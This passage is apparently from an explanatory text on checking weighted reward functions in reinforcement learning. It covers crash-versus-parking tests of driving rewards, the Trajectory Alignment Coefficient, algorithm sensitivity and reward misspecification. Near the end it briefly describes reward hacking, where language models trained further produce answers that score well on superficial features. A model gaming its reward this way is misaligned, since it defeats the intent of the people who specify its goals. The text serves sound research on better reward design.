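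In the experiments, the ranking seems to matter more than the schedule. The full method solved 80.0% of the MATH500 problems with 0.9 calls per problem. Replacing the schedule with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reduced accuracy only to 79.1%, with the same number of calls, while removing the ranking stage reduced it to 76.3% and raised the number of calls to 1.1. An agent trained for accuracy alone solved 77.8% with 2.1 calls.

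No schedule can help when every attempt fails in the same way. Rangapur and colleagues give the example of a page with a chart that the model never transcribes correctly. All the attempts get the same score, so the model learns nothing about charts from that page, however much weight charts carry.

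## Checking a finished set of weights against people's preferences

A designer can test a finished set of weights before anyone relies on the agent. The quickest test, which needs no training, is to pick two sequences of events that nearly everyone would rank the same way, calculate the weighted score of each, and check that the preferred one scores higher.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to other researchers' published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 of them in detail, writing to the researchers when the papers left something out. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the car that crashes the higher score. The table shows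 five of the nine, and only the first two pass.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Town driving | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and the paper's later results follow from that figure.)

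For example, the town-driving reward gives the car 1 point per metre, so the car earns 500 points for half of a one-kilometre trip. Total damage in a collision subtracts 0.00002 points, and leaving the lane completely subtracts 2.

One wrongly ranked pair proves that the weighted sum does not rank all policies as people do, but ranking a pair correctly proves much less, as the two reward functions that passed show.

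### Finding the crash rate that a reward function permits

Real drivers face a small chance of a crash, not a certain one. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a safe arrival must be for driving to score the same as staying parked. The continuity axiom guarantees that this probability exists if arriving beats parking and parking beats crashing. Let G be the total undiscounted reward of a trip and p the probability of arriving safely. Then

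G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

At the intersection, the car loses 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for arriving.

1. A successful turn takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so its return is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps, for a return of −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
3. A parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, for a return of −1.
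4. Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about 5.06 successful turns per crash.
5. A turn is about 0.02 km long, and each crash adds half a turn, so the car covers 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision.

Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 120 metres scores higher than a parked one. The reward function for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, with a threshold of 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used US crash statistics to estimate how often drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even the strictest reward function favours driving over parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

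The drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per collision. By the same equation, the penalty for a collision at the intersection would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to reach that threshold.

The threshold also depends on less obvious settings, such as the time limit. Some of the intersection scenarios have a limit of 60 seconds. If the turn itself is unchanged, a parked car then loses 3 points instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 0.05 km. A car that stays parked loses more points under a longer time limit, which makes crashing relatively more acceptable.

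One objection is that a heavy collision penalty would ruin training, because an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn not to drive at all and would never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin training with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The second option changes only the weight used in training, while the weights that describe the preference stay fixed.

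A reward function with a sensible crash threshold can still have other faults. Of the 19 publications, 13 rewarded particular ways of driving as well as results. For example, one penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Changing the weights cannot fix some of these faults. Suppose one objective measures progress as the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway and a car that cancels half its trips but completes the others both average 50%. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes. If the two cars also tie on every other objective, they get the same score under any weights, so the designer has to add an objective.

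### Measuring agreement over many pairs

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many such comparisons into one number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did in a run, or pairs of gambles over trajectories. The designer then ranks the same pairs by their expected return under the reward function. The coefficient is

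(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, more than parking, though most people would rather stay parked. Of the six pairs these four options form, only this one is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

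The coefficient can detect the fault described in the first section, where a weighting puts the right policy first but misranks the others. The delivery robot's owner ranks creeping first, the lane second and dashing third. Equal weights reproduce this ranking and score 1. Weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety swap the lane and the dash, and score 0.33.

However, the coefficient counts errors without measuring how serious they are. In the driving example, the weights score 0.67 even though an agent using them would accept a 10% chance of a crash. The score also depends on which pairs the person sees. If the robot's owner gives safety strict priority, the earlier example's weights of 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on safety get a perfect score on waiting, dashing, creeping and the lane. But these weights misrank a 50/50 gamble between creeping and the lane, and adding it lowers the score to 0.8.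 A test for strict priority therefore has to include gambles.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that three changes to a reward function leave the coefficient unchanged, as they should: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a constant to every reward, and *potential-based shaping*. This shaping gives each state a value Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(first state), so the ranking stays the same if all the runs start in the same way.

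The proofs assume that runs never end. If the delivery robot earned an extra point for every step until it reached the door, then at equal weights the lane would move from second place to first only because it takes the longest.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In a small grid world, coefficients based on 12 trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to screen reward functions for a racing game and found that it predicted which trained agents people would prefer only with a large enough set of comparisons. Its design runs collected at most 40 comparisons, probably too few for the screening to help much.

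### Whether the coefficient helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with an added chart of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

The test was easier than it looks from these figures. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward function averaged less than 2 points, on a task where the best policy earns about 96. The "expert" ranking was also based on the performance measure later used to judge which choice was right. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people avoid very bad reward functions when the reference ranking is reliable.

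In a second, more demanding study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set all eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, and one of the researchers judged pairs of video clips by eye. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. Both averages are very uncertain because the groups had only six and five members. Designers who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it did not save much work.

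Tuning weights to raise the coefficient also makes the coefficient less useful as a check. With eight weights that can be positive or negative, a designer can reproduce almost any set of preferences between eight pairs. The designer should therefore hold back some comparisons and test the final weights on those.

### Changing the learning algorithm

Weights can also work well only because they suit one learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the same kind of grid world. The agent has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. A reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

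One experiment trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Training new agents with a single setting changed produced an almost completely different ranking. The rank correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Another comparison used four learning algorithms and 107 reward functions written by experts. Five of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

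Chance differences between training runs lower these correlations, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but certain gaps are too large for that. Over 30 runs with each algorithm, agents trained with one reward function averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger under DDQN and about 15,000 under A2C.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, which is a lenient definition because one algorithm is enough. In an extreme case, an expert gave up a reward function that scored 138,092 under DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

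The grid world is small enough to compute the best policy for each submitted reward function and check directly whether it is the one people want. It was for 25 of the 30 reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One that failed gave the agent 0.5 points for each step it was hungry but not thirsty, so when the food was far away, the agent did best by staying hungry and collecting those points. Most of the experts had rated how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up over a run.

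Weights that pass in one layout may therefore fail in another. If an agent does badly under one algorithm, the weights may still describe the preference correctly, because that algorithm may be unable to learn from them.

### Whether it matters how bad policies rank

All nine driving reward functions give their highest score to arriving safely. Their designers could reply that how crashing compares with parking doesn't matter, since a perfect driver would do neither.

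As the first section explained, this reply assumes that training finds the best policy. It fails for driving because every policy a car can actually follow carries some risk of a crash. Choosing between driving and staying parked then means comparing a gamble with a safe option, and the result depends on how far a crash ranks below staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues add that if an agent learns while it works, its early mistakes count too.

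The experiments by Booth and colleagues are some evidence against the reply. All 107 of the experts' reward functions made the right policy optimal in the easiest layouts, yet their results varied greatly between algorithms. The evidence is inconclusive because some of the functions made the wrong policy optimal in harder layouts, which could explain part of the variation.

A correct ranking does not guarantee good results either. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger ranks every policy correctly by definition, but it gave the best results of the 107 reward functions under only two of the four algorithms. A designer may therefore need one reward function to state the preference and another to help the agent learn.

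### Training a stronger agent

Wrong weights can be harmless until an agent becomes more capable. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants equal weights, but the designer sets 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety. While the robot can only creep or take the lane, it creeps, which is also what the owner wants. Once it learns to dash, it does so, which raises its score under the designer's weights from 4.74 to 4.95 but lowers its score under the owner's from 3.04 to 2.25.

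In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured how well the agents did on the true ones. Four of the nine flawed reward functions had the right objectives but the wrong weights.

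As the neural networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Only one of those five involved wrong weights. In that case, a traffic controller's penalty for lane changes was too small, and its behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In the Atari game, putting too little weight on smooth movement did not lower the true reward as the network grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

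Wrong weights may do less damage than wrong objectives because the loss they cause is limited. If an agent maximises the weighted sum exactly, its loss under the true weights cannot exceed the error in each weight times the range of that objective's return, added up over all objectives. For the robot, this limit is 0.2 × 3.10 + 0.2 × 4.50 = 1.52, and the actual loss is 0.79. However, the limit can grow with the agent's capability, because a more capable agent can reach more extreme returns, which widens the ranges.

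Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even when the true reward fell. A high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on runs from today's agent is therefore weak evidence that the weights will match people's preferences on runs from a stronger agent.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers, but further training can produce unusual answers that score well because of superficial features. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and an irrelevant feature. Its example shows that training on such a reward can lower the share of acceptable answers, even if the reward predicted quality well before training, because it gives positive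 weight to a feature that should have none.

Training the agent more strongly can show whether the weights still lead to the policy people want when the agent has more options. A good result applies only up to the capability level tested. Some of the changes between levels were abrupt, so a steady trend gives little assurance about the next level.

### Agents that take the weights as an input

Some agents learn a single policy that accepts any weights, so a user can change priorities without retraining. The designer of such an agent also has to check that changing the weights changes the behaviour as intended. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, call this property *controllability*. They ran agents at 30 evenly spaced weightings and calculated, for each objective, the rank correlation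 between its weight and its return. The table gives the results for three games.

| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combinations 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | Food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| MOBA (a team battle game) | Death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

In Tetris, all three weights worked as intended. In Snake, increasing the weight on the corpse objective reduced its return, which may indicate a fault in the reward design. In the battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect.

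The usual measures for such agents did not reveal these problems. One of them, *hypervolume*, measures how much of the space of possible returns an agent's results dominate. In Snake and the battle game, an agent that ignored the weights had the highest hypervolume because it played well enough to make up for its lack of variety.

A correlation below 1 is not always a fault. If the delivery robot follows the best policy at speed weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, its correlation for speed is 0.94, because it has only three policies to choose from and many weights lead to the same one. With three or more objectives, an objective's return can fall when its weight rises, even if the agent always follows the best policy. Suppose one policy returns (5, 5, 0) and another returns (0, 0, 10). Changing the weights from (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.4, 0, 0.6) raises the first weight, but the best policy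 switches from the first to the second, and the first objective's return drops from 5 to 0. A fairer test would raise one weight and keep the others in proportion to each other.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights partway through a Tetris game, from an even split between combinations and dropping pieces to rotation alone. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often. Even a well-justified priority schedule depends on this ability, because an agent that responds slowly or not at all to new weights will not follow the schedule.

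High correlations show that returns move in the right direction, but not that they move by the right amount or that the policy at each setting is Pareto optimal. They also don't show that the weights users enter reflect what they want, so users' choices still need to be checked with the comparisons described above.
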